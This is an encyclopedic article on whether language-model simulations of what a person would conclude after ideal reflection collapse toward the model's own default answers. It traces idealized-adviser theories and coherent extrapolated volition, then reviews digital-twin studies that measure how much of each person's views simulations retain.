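# Whether Loss of Fidelity Undermines AI Simulations of People's Reflective Moral Conclusions

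## Simulating what a person would conclude after ideal reflection

People revise their moral views when they learn more, hear better arguments or have longer to think. An old idea in ethics takes as its standard what a person would conclude after reflecting under ideal conditions, with full information, clear reasoning and ample time. The moral view they would then hold is their *reflective endpoint*. No one has ever reached theirs, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed that an advanced AI could work out the endpoint of one person, or of all humanity, and use it as a guide.

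Language models make it easy to try a crude version of this simulation. A model can read someone's survey answers or interviews and then answer further questions in that person's place, so a user can ask it what the person would believe after a thousand years of careful thought. The model will answer fluently, but its answer may have little to do with the person. Simulations may get worse as questions move further from what the model knows about someone, and questions about ideal reflection seem about as far from that as possible.

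### Idealized advisers

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to believe that any ideal observer would react against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* entry, Firth required this observer to be "omniscient, omnipercipient, impartial, dispassionate, consistent, but otherwise normal". An omnipercipient observer can vividly imagine what anything would be like. Firth chose these traits by asking what people already treat as grounds for rejecting a moral judgment, such as ignorance or bias. Richard Brandt focused instead on a person's own desires, which he considered rational if they would survive exposure to the relevant facts and logic. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that talk of rational desires could then replace talk of the good and the right.

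Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism" treats the idealized self as an adviser. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete knowledge of A's psychology, circumstances and history, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton calls the idealized person A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation. This may differ from what A+ would want for itself, because A+ may have no use for things that A needs, such as an encyclopedia. Railton meant this as an account of a person's non-moral good, and it still draws criticism, for example in Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

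Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, gave the general form of the theory, which is that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis had to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and any simulation has to settle the same two questions. In the symposium Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith offered a narrower dispositional theory, about rightness. Smith's later version uses an adviser, as Railton's does. On this version, to think an act desirable is to think that a fully rational version of yourself, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires, would want you to want it. Smith also argued that fully rational people would end up with the same desires wherever they started, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as controversial.

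These theories have critics. *On the limits of idealized values*, for example, argues that an idealized self cannot be the privileged standard some hope for. A philosopher can still defend one of the theories without computing what an idealized person would want, but a designer who wants an AI to compute this has to consider whether the theory idealizes a particular person. Firth's observer is not a particular person, so a machine could try to simulate it while knowing nothing about its user. Railton's A+ is an idealized version of a particular person, A. A simulation of A+ has probably failed if it would have given the same result starting from A's neighbor, unless Smith is right that idealized people's desires converge.

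### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed using the idealized self as a goal for AI. It argued that a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of everyone alive should start from what humanity would want under four conditions. The essay's recurring character, Fred, wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred is after, as distinct from what he asks for.

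The first condition, that we "knew more", covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. The second, that we "thought faster", covers cases where someone has the facts but hasn't finished thinking them through. For example, someone with an elaborate scheme for fetching a banana would see a simpler one after another week of thought. The third is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The fourth, that we "had grown up farther together", accounts for the way people form their views in company, which extrapolating each person alone would get wrong. The AI would then act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would give more weight to strong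 and settled wishes than to weak or self-contradictory ones.

Extrapolations differ in what Yudkowsky calls *distance*, which measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated view to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps toward it were. The distance is short in the diamond case, because Fred would agree once told where the diamond is. At a long distance, the present person finds the view incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education first, and different possible Freds would then write different code. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*. When spread and self-contradiction grow too large, the AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or stops.

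The essay also warns that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one. A designer could, for example, replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves and call the whole process an extrapolation of Fred's volition.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reduces the individual part of the idea to more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and better self-knowledge. It advises against trying this with the first advanced AI. Researchers still discuss the proposal two decades on. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with its move from actual wants to idealized ones but reject it as a target for AI because it "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". They would instead train AI for factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, which developers can already check against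 something outside the model.

### Leike's proposal to use language models

Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that might work from a complete readout of a person's brain. Language models could work instead from text, which is easier to obtain. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, published "A proposal for importing society's values" in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Its subtitle described the aim as building towards coherent extrapolated volition with language models.

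The proposal was based on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a contested question, debate it and decide. Leike (2023) estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much for the millions of small value judgments that go into training a chatbot. Under the plan, developers would first collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a particular tricky request. They would then pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on those questions, with AI assistants supplying the facts, and record everything. Next, they would train a language model to imitate each participant, using a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped that participant's views. Finally, they would pose new questions to many copies of the model, each with a different background, let the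 copies deliberate and combine the results.

Leike considered three ways to tell whether the imitation worked. The first was the standard training measure of how well a model predicts recorded text, which mostly rewards matching its phrasing. The second was to ask the participants how well the model represented them. The third, which was closest to what mattered, was to check whether a simulated mini-public reached the same decision as a real one. This was also the most expensive because it requires running a real mini-public.

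In the post, Leike expected that performance could always drop on questions unlike the training cases and on very unusual opinions. Leike also thought it was technically hard, with the models of 2023, to make a simulated debater learn about a new subject and change its mind as a person would. Making the simulated people smarter was a further problem because education tends to change people's values as well as their competence. To address these problems, Leike proposed to keep checking results against real people, which works only when the simulated background belongs to an actual person who is available to deliberate.

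That condition explains why the proposal does not try to simulate what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Leike noted that full extrapolation would require simulating people who update their views over time, and therefore simulating moral progress. Leike preferred to represent present values, wait for real people to change their minds and then record new deliberations, which limits moral progress to the pace at which humans make it.

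Researchers have since built parts of this. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists systems that summarize what participants write, combine opinions into statements with wide support, and represent individuals' judgments in collective decisions. However, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) concluded that its results weigh against substituting simulated participants for a public in policy decisions. It used survey data from South Korea's Shin-Kori deliberation, in which citizens considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. This finding concerns ordinary deliberation over a few weeks, where there is a real group to compare with.

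### How a simulation is made

Systems that simulate one person differ in detail but follow the same four steps. In an invented example, Ana, a retired nurse, has answered two hundred survey questions and sat for a two-hour interview, and someone wants to know whether she would conclude, after ideal reflection, that insects' interests matter morally.

1. **Collect data about the person.** The survey answers and the interview are the *conditioning data*. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, which sketches a personal AI adviser, would add online behavior and readings from wearable devices. Lang recommends a mixture, because people can misdescribe themselves and behavioral records are easy to misread.
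2. **Condition the model on the data.** The simplest method is to place the data in the prompt, the text that a model reads before answering, with an instruction to answer as Ana would. Developers can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the person's own words.
3. **Pose the question with the idealizing conditions.** The prompt might ask what Ana would think if she knew everything relevant about insect nervous systems, had weighed every serious argument and had as long as she liked.
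4. **Read off the answer.** This can be a single reply or the pattern across many.

*Fidelity* is how closely such a simulation's answers match those the real person gives or would give. After the second step, anyone can measure it by asking Ana the same questions. That comparison is no longer possible after the third step, because the Ana who has weighed every serious argument is not available to question.

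In a well-known study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lang reports that readers, from undergraduates to Dennett scholars, could not reliably tell the answers of this model, DigiDan, from Dennett's own. But Dennett had published an enormous amount and could supply answers for the comparison. Ana has left behind only an interview and a survey, and a simulation of what she would conclude after ideal reflection can't be checked the same way, because that version of her has never existed to give answers.

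Lang's proposed adviser would keep two models of its user, one of the user today and one of the person the user aspires to be, and would give advice meant to narrow the gap. This resembles Yudkowsky's third condition. But an aspiration is something a user can state now, and Lang warns that it may be incomplete, contradictory or different next year. After ideal reflection, the user could well conclude that they had aspired to the wrong thing.

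### The objection in three premises and a conclusion

Stating the objection exactly requires three more terms. A question is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the cases on which developers trained or tested the model. For a model trained on ten thousand people's opinions on taxes, a question about a new tax is similar to those cases, but a question about what a taxpayer would believe after centuries of thought is much less so. The *model's prior* is what the model would answer with little or no information about the person. It comes partly from the text the model first learned from and partly from later training, in which developers shape how the model responds. The *default answer* is the prior's answer to a particular question, such as what the model would say about insects if someone deleted Ana's interview and survey from the prompt.

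The argument then runs:

1. Fidelity falls as questions move further from the conditioning data and the training data. (This fall is *fidelity decay*.)
2. The reflective endpoint is very far from both.
3. Where fidelity is low, the model's prior supplies the answer.
4. So the simulated endpoint is mostly the model's own default answer and only slightly the person's.

Premise 1 is the easiest to test because real people can answer the same questions as their simulations. The relevant studies build simulations from people's interviews or survey answers, then compare the simulations' answers with those people's own, both on topics close to the source data and on topics further from it. The most important result is how quickly accuracy declines as the topics get further from the data. If the decline is slow, a simulation of Ana would still reflect much of her own thinking even on topics far from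 her data.

No experiment can test premise 2 directly. The nearest evidence comes from people who change their minds after an argument or a weekend of deliberation, because researchers can check whether simulations of them shift in the same direction and by the same amount. The meaning of "far" is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky uses distance to mean how hard a view would be to explain to the person who will one day hold it, whereas the objection needs the view to be far from the data. A conclusion that would baffle Ana today may be far in the first sense but not the second, if the model was trained on a hundred philosophy papers that discuss it, though that training would not be enough to predict whether Ana would accept it.

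Premise 3 is the separate claim that when a simulation loses track of a person, its errors lean toward the default. The simulation could instead give random answers, or exaggerate the few details it has and turn Ana into a caricature of a retired nurse. (Leike listed stereotyping among the drawbacks of the 2023 proposal.) Researchers can look for a lean toward the default by running the same questions with and without the person's data.

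An informal version of the premise appeared in the comments under *Alignment*, a forum post about instructing an AI to do what its user would have wanted. One commenter recognized the instruction as a one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal. Another argued that a language model asked for something nobody has yet produced, such as blueprints for a working fusion plant, will predict what a fabricated version would look like. The internet has no transcripts from people who have finished reflecting, though it has a great deal of writing about what wise people supposedly conclude.

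The step to 4 depends on *retention*, the share of a person's departure from the default answer that survives in the simulation. "Mostly the model's" is true only if retention at the endpoint is low. If it is low, the failure will be hard to see. Yudkowsky's potted plant would produce nonsense, and the AI of the 2004 essay stops when its extrapolations become chaotic. But a model that falls back on its prior may give consistent, well-argued answers, and may give nearly the same ones for Ana and for a neighbor who disagrees with her about everything. A system that looks for agreement among extrapolated people would count this as coherence. A faithful simulation would also produce agreement if Smith were right that rational people converge, so agreement alone cannot show whether a simulation is faithful.

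Four replies accept that some fidelity is lost and try to keep the method useful. The first is to report calibrated uncertainty, so that the stated confidence matches the actual error. The second is to compare results across an ensemble of many runs or several models. The third is stepwise extrapolation, which simulates reflection as a chain of small changes, each starting from the last. The fourth is to add human checkpoints, where the real person examines the simulated view and can correct or reject it before the process continues.

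## How the model's prior replaces missing information about a person

All four replies depend on how much of the person the simulation preserves. A small formal model can define this amount exactly. The formal model is this reference's own simplification of a standard result in statistics, and it describes real language models only roughly.

### A formula for retention

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strongly Ana would agree, after ideal reflection, that insects' interests matter. Her true answer is *m* + *D*, where *m* is the default answer and *D* is her deviation from it. If the default is 70 and her true answer is 30, *D* is −40.

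A simulator has only noisy evidence about *D*, such as Ana's interview and survey. The noisier the evidence, the less weight a good predictor gives it, so the prediction moves only part of the way from the default to where the evidence points. Ana might have given a slightly different interview on another day. On average over all the evidence she might have supplied, the simulated answer is

*m* + *sD*

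where *s* is retention. If people's deviations and the noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centered on zero, the value of *s* that gives the smallest squared error is

*s* = *T*² / (*T*² + *N*²)

Here *T* is the spread of deviations among people and *N* is the spread of the noise, both measured as standard deviations. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025), a statistics paper, gives the same formula in different notation and calls the result a shrinkage factor. *s* is 1/2 when the noise is as large as the differences between people, and 0.1 when it is three times as large.

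In this normal case, *s* also equals the squared correlation between prediction and truth. The evidence has variance *T*² + *N*² and covariance *T*² with the true deviation, so the squared correlation is *T*⁴ / (*T*² × (*T*² + *N*²)), which simplifies to *s*. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore mean retention of 0.09.

Distance enters through *N*. An interview about Ana's working life is decent evidence about her views on hospital funding, weaker evidence about her views on insects, and weaker still about what she would think of insects after centuries of argument. As *N* grows, *s* falls toward zero and the simulated answer slides toward *m*. (*T* may change too. If Smith was right that rational people's desires converge, *T* is close to zero at the endpoint and there are few differences between people left to lose.)

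Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split real survey answers in nearly the same way, but they measured deviations from the average human answer instead of the model's default. Their results show that retention can differ from the squared correlation. In general, retention is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of simulated spread to human spread, and that ratio equals the correlation only for an optimal predictor. In one large set of studies they reanalyzed, the correlation was about 0.2 but the ratio was 0.63, so the simulated people differed from one another more than the evidence about them justified. Retention was therefore roughly 0.13, compared with the 0.04 that the squared correlation would suggest.

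Many neural networks behave somewhat like a statistician's estimator when their inputs are unfamiliar, though they need not. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs drifted toward a constant close to the best single answer a network could give without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms, which are the same for every input, came to dominate. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a network.

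Other networks fail by extending their last trend until their outputs become extreme. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network can't do this if its outputs are probabilities, and layers that normalize its internal signals also limit it. Language models have both features. But none of the networks that Kang and colleagues tested was imitating a person, so their results are evidence about a general tendency, not about simulations of Ana.

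### Why simulated people seem to converge

Suppose the default is 70, retention is 0.1, and two people's true endpoints are 30 and 90. Their simulations average 70 − 4 = 66 and 70 + 2 = 72. These averages are 6 points apart instead of 60, so anyone who saw only the simulations would think that reflection had nearly reconciled the two people.

The error is larger for the person further from the default, at 36 points against 18. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern when they gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire for each person. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but the error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people who were least open and 0.2 for the quarter who were most open.

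The same compression affects whole populations. If true endpoints have a spread of 20 around the default and retention is 0.1, the implied noise is 60 and the simulated endpoints have a spread of only 6.3. This follows from a theorem that Louis proved for normal distributions in 1984 and Ghosh later generalized. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains that the best estimates of many quantities vary less, as a group, than the quantities themselves should be expected to vary.

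Now suppose everyone really does converge on 70. If the simulator still gives its evidence a weight of 0.1, noise alone gives the simulated endpoints a spread of 6.0, compared with 6.3 if humanity stays deeply divided. Someone would have to know the noise very precisely to tell these apart. If everyone converged on 40 instead, the simulations would still average 67. Agreement among simulated endpoints is therefore weak evidence of moral convergence when retention is low, because Yudkowsky's AI would find about as much agreement whether people converged or stayed divided.

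In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an AI agent that started from that person's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. The reasoning agents reached full agreement in 91% of groups even when they could not see each other's messages, which a shared default can explain but persuasion can't. When Shao reworded the puzzle to remove its well-known answer, nearly all the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. However, this puzzle had a correct solution, and on a subjective task Shao found that agents converged too little.

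Simulated groups can also lack variety from the start. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports that groups of five agents discussing citizens' assembly topics began with about a third of the diversity of views in real assemblies. The agents' views then moved slightly apart, whereas the people's views had moved closer together. These agents were not playing particular people, so their similarity mostly reflects the models' defaults. Flechtner warns against mistaking "convergence among the already-similar" for the integration of different perspectives.

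### When shrinkage is a fault

Pulling an estimate toward a prior is the best way to minimize squared error if the prior correctly describes the population, as *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) notes. With the numbers above, taking the evidence at face value would give a typical error of 60 points, while the shrunken prediction has a typical error of 19. But answering 70 for everybody, without reading a single interview, has a typical error of 20, so nearly all of the shrunken prediction's accuracy comes from the default.

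Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured this pull directly. They built simulations of people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their simulations new questions from 19 studies. They also ran the model with no personal data to get its default answers. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, the simulations were on average 0.175 away from the model's default answers and 0.252 away from the people's answers. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, and it is one for someone who wants a stand-in for a person. But an optimal predictor would also be closer to the default than to the person whenever *s* is below 1/2, because its typical distance is √*s* × *T* from the default and √(1 − *s*) × *T* from the person.

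The prediction becomes misleading when it is reported as "Ana would conclude 66," because this presents the model's default as her own view. An honest report would be "Our best guess about Ana is 66, and it would be about the same for anyone." Someone estimating the average opinion of a large group may not care about the distinction, but a proposal to act on Ana's reflective endpoint depends on it.

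A designer could stretch the simulated answers until they vary as much as real ones, but this would add no information about who believes what. Constrained Bayes, a statistical method for stretching answers this way, amounts in the normal case to replacing *s* with its square root. In the example, it restores the spread to 20 but raises the typical error to about 23, which is worse than answering 70 for everyone. Ahn and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a model on people's earlier answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model captured less of what was specific to each person.

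### Three kinds of prior

So far *m* has been a single number, but it can come from the average opinion in text, a stereotype of the person's group, or the values that developers train into an assistant. These sources can give different numbers.

The average opinion in text is easiest to see in base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three base models answer 59 survey questions about economics as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The models got the pattern of differences between groups roughly right, but made them only about 70% as large as they really are.

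The model falls back on a stereotype when the data identify the person's group but contain little about the question. For Ana, it then uses whatever it associates with retired nurses. When Peng and colleagues gave the model only 14 demographic facts about each person, its answers were 0.132 away from those of the full simulations, closer than either the default or the real people's answers were. The hundreds of further answers used in the full simulations had moved them only a little from the demographic type.

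Stereotypes can also push simulated people too far apart, so disagreement among simulations doesn't prove fidelity. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the post-trained versions of the same models, which developers had trained further to act as assistants, produced differences between groups roughly twice as large as the real ones. When Flechtner gave agents value profiles that summarized clusters of real participants, the agents' starting diversity exceeded the human level by nearly half. In the formula, retention was above 1 for the part of *D* that a person shares with a group, but it could still be close to 0 for the part that is the person's own.

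The values trained into an assistant matter most for moral questions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's default assistant persona corresponds to a particular direction in its internal activity, and that prompts and some kinds of conversation can move the model away from it. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model asked to play a person may be simulating an assistant playing that person, though they allow that the training may only make the model's outputs less varied. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behavior, found that models trained to follow instructions did worse on questions where people disagreed more, as they do on contested moral questions, while base models did better.

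The assistant's values differ from the human average. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most of the models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did, and each developer's larger models were further from the human baseline. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a shift in a similar direction. During debates, agents playing Republicans consistently moved toward the Democrats' positions, while agents playing Democrats stayed roughly where they started, rather than both sides moving as they would in an ordinary compromise.

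If the model's default differs from the average of people's true endpoints, the simulated average is off by 1 − *s* times that difference, so the error grows as retention (*s*) falls. For example, if the true endpoints average 55 and the default is 70, then at *s* = 0.1 the simulated endpoints average 68.5. Researchers can partly separate the three priors by running the same question with no personal data, with demographics only, and with the full data, on both a base model and its post-trained version.

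### How retention might fall with distance

The formula gives *s* for a known amount of noise, but not how fast the noise grows with distance, *d*. Three decay curves cover a useful range of possibilities. In exponential decay, *s* = exp(−*d*), each unit of distance removes the same fraction of the remaining *s*. A faster decay, *s* = exp(−*d*²), is gradual at first and then steep. A slower decay, *s* = 1/(1 + *d*), has a long tail and follows from the formula if each unit of distance adds the same amount of noise variance.

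Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how far new inputs are from a model's training data. Kang and colleagues had to make their own measure by training a second, simple model to tell the two apart and scoring how well it did. This score reaches its maximum once the two are perfectly distinguishable, so it could not separate a question that is far from Ana's data from one that is much farther.

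The distance at which *s* = 1/2 is a natural reference point because beyond it the prior supplies most of the answer. The table rescales the three shapes so that they all reach 1/2 at the same distance.

| Distance, as a multiple of the distance where *s* = 1/2 | Slower | Exponential | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
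| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

The shape also determines whether breaking a long extrapolation into small steps helps or hurts. The three shapes are hard to tell apart close to the data, and the one that looks best there falls to near zero soonest. A simulation with high fidelity on questions similar to Ana's interview could therefore retain a quarter of her deviation at three times the halfway distance, or almost none of it.

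## How well simulations match individuals on familiar and new questions

To test premise 1 directly, researchers would ask the same people questions that differ to varying degrees from the data used to simulate them, and measure how the simulations' accuracy changes. Most researchers have instead used one degree of difference and one scoring method. The scoring method affects the results about as much as the degree of difference does.

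### Questions close to the data

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) is the best-known test of simulations on questions close to the data they are given. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. For each person, a language model was given the interview, the survey answers or both, and was asked to answer as that person would. It was never given the person's answer to the question being tested.

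The second round was needed because people do not always give the same answer twice. Participants repeated their earlier GSS answers 79.5% of the time. The 2024 version of the study became known for finding that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. The simulations in the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, do slightly better. With the interview alone, they match 69.4% of answers, which is 87% of the rate at which people matched themselves. With the interview and the survey together, they match 72.8%, or 92% of that rate.

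These percentages look less impressive when compared with giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which scores 59.3%, already 75% of people's consistency with themselves (79.5%). A more informative scale would run from 59.3% to 79.5%. On that scale, a simulation given only demographic facts covers about a twentieth of the distance, one given the interview covers half, and one given the combined data covers two-thirds.

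Two-thirds is still a strong result and counts against the objection. Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with the same model's default answers, given no information about anyone. The simulations built from the combined data matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and the default answers 64% of the time. Agreement on multiple-choice questions only roughly measures distance, but the closer match to the person than to the default suggests that retention was above 1/2.

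The test questions were closely related to the interviews, though. The researchers removed GSS questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An interview with Ana is unlikely to contain either the views she would hold after centuries of reflection or a basis for inferring them.

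A second well-known dataset, Twin-2K-500, uses a survey instead of an interview. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, and later repeated 88 of the questions. According to Peng and colleagues, simulations of these people were 72% accurate on withheld questions, or 88% of the people's own consistency. In most of these studies, *accuracy* means closeness on the answer scale, not exact agreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simulation that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 83.3%.

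Accuracy can be high even if every simulated person gives the same answer, so researchers often add a second measure, the correlation across people on each question. This is high only if the simulations correctly predict which people give higher answers than others. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) reported both measures for 500 members of a long-running German household survey. They built simulations from each member's other answers and tested them on 183 withheld questions. Across 60 combinations of model and method, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590.

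### New studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues' 19 studies of the pull toward the default also tested simulations on questions further from the data. The studies covered 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes toward algorithms that screen job applicants. The researchers fixed the outcomes and the scoring in advance, then varied how much information about each person they gave the model, GPT-4.1.

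| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because even a random point on a scale is often not far from the right one. The full simulations improved on that by 0.119, but the model achieved 0.105 of the improvement while knowing nothing about the person. Adding the rest of the survey record to the demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. (The correlation in the third row is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

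The simulations look better when judged by correlation. Correlations were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly higher with the full record than with demographics. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, and full simulations might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is one point off, but the full simulations put the two people in the right order.

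An average correlation of 0.197 is still low, a third of what Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained on withheld questions from the survey that supplied their data. Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, up to Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

### Separating the person from the average answer

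The gap between 88% of people's own consistency and a correlation of 0.197 is puzzling because the simulated people came from the same pool. Ahn and colleagues explained most of the gap by splitting each answer into four parts.

Suppose Ana rates her support for stricter animal welfare laws at 85 out of 100, and a month later at 79.

1. **Item mean.** The average person answers 60. This part is the same for everyone.
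2. **Person signal.** On all kinds of questions, Ana tends to answer about 5 points higher than other people do.
3. **Person-by-item signal.** Ana supports these laws more strongly than her general tendency would suggest, by a further 17 points. This part is specific to Ana and to the question.
4. **Noise.** The remaining 3 points, up the first time and down the second, reflect whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

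The second and third parts together make up the *stable signal*, the portion of a person's deviation from the average that persists. The third part matters most for moral questions because a habit of choosing high numbers is not really a moral view.

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to separate stable differences between people from noise. They estimated that 38.8% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean is noise and 61.2% is stable signal. The stable signal consists of 6.4 percentage points of person signal and 54.8 points of person-by-item signal, so most of the variation between people's answers is both stable and specific to the question.

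The simulations recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the simulations' low figure does not mean that people are unpredictable.

Ahn and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three other public datasets: the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, SocSci210 (a collection of 210 social science experiments), and a US election survey. In the table, the baseline prediction for each person is the average of other people's real answers to the question. The last column is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the simulations explain. Accuracy is comparable only within a row because its definition varies by dataset.

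| Dataset | Simulation's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| SocSci210, studies not used in training | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The baseline scored higher than the simulations in every comparison. On Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of people's consistency with themselves, so a simulation can reach 88% or 89% without telling people apart well. The simulations still contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the mega-study predictions so that each person received someone else's, the explained share fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

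The baseline has the advantage of using other people's real answers to the question being tested. So does a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, that Ahn and colleagues trained on those answers and the same records. The regression explained 9.0% of the deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models, so the records held more information about each person than the models extracted. A simulation of ideal reflection would lack this advantage, because nobody can supply answers from people who have finished reflecting.

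Park and colleagues' results look much better than these. Scoring explains only part of the difference, because their simulations beat the most common answer by 13 percentage points. Park and colleagues also had interviews as well as surveys, a newer model, and test questions mostly about attitudes. Ahn and colleagues analyzed only public data, and Park and colleagues had not released their data when Peng and colleagues wrote, so the two studies don't show how much each difference contributed.

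### Near and far within one study

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence for premise 1, because the people and the scoring stay the same while the questions change. The clearest comparison is in Park and colleagues' data. Besides the GSS, their participants played five games in which they divided money, trusted a stranger with it or contributed to a common pot. The interviews and surveys that had greatly improved predictions of attitudes did not improve predictions of choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the combined data, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The correlation with people's choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to between 0.45 and 0.50 with richer data.

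Noise cannot explain this, because the participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90. Interviews can evidently predict people's answers well but their behavior poorly. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when money is at stake. The simulations also chose more like the self-interested players of economic theory than real people do, and richer data did not correct this.

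Ahn and colleagues found an even sharper contrast among the Twin-2K-500 questions. The person-by-item signal that the model recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten items about support for particular policies, but 0.4% on 29 other items. People's stable, question-specific views accounted for about half of the variance in both sets, so the model had about as much to recover in each. The records included party and political ideology, which probably explains the better result on policy. Ahn and colleagues do not claim to know whether the records lacked relevant information for the other items or the model failed to use it.

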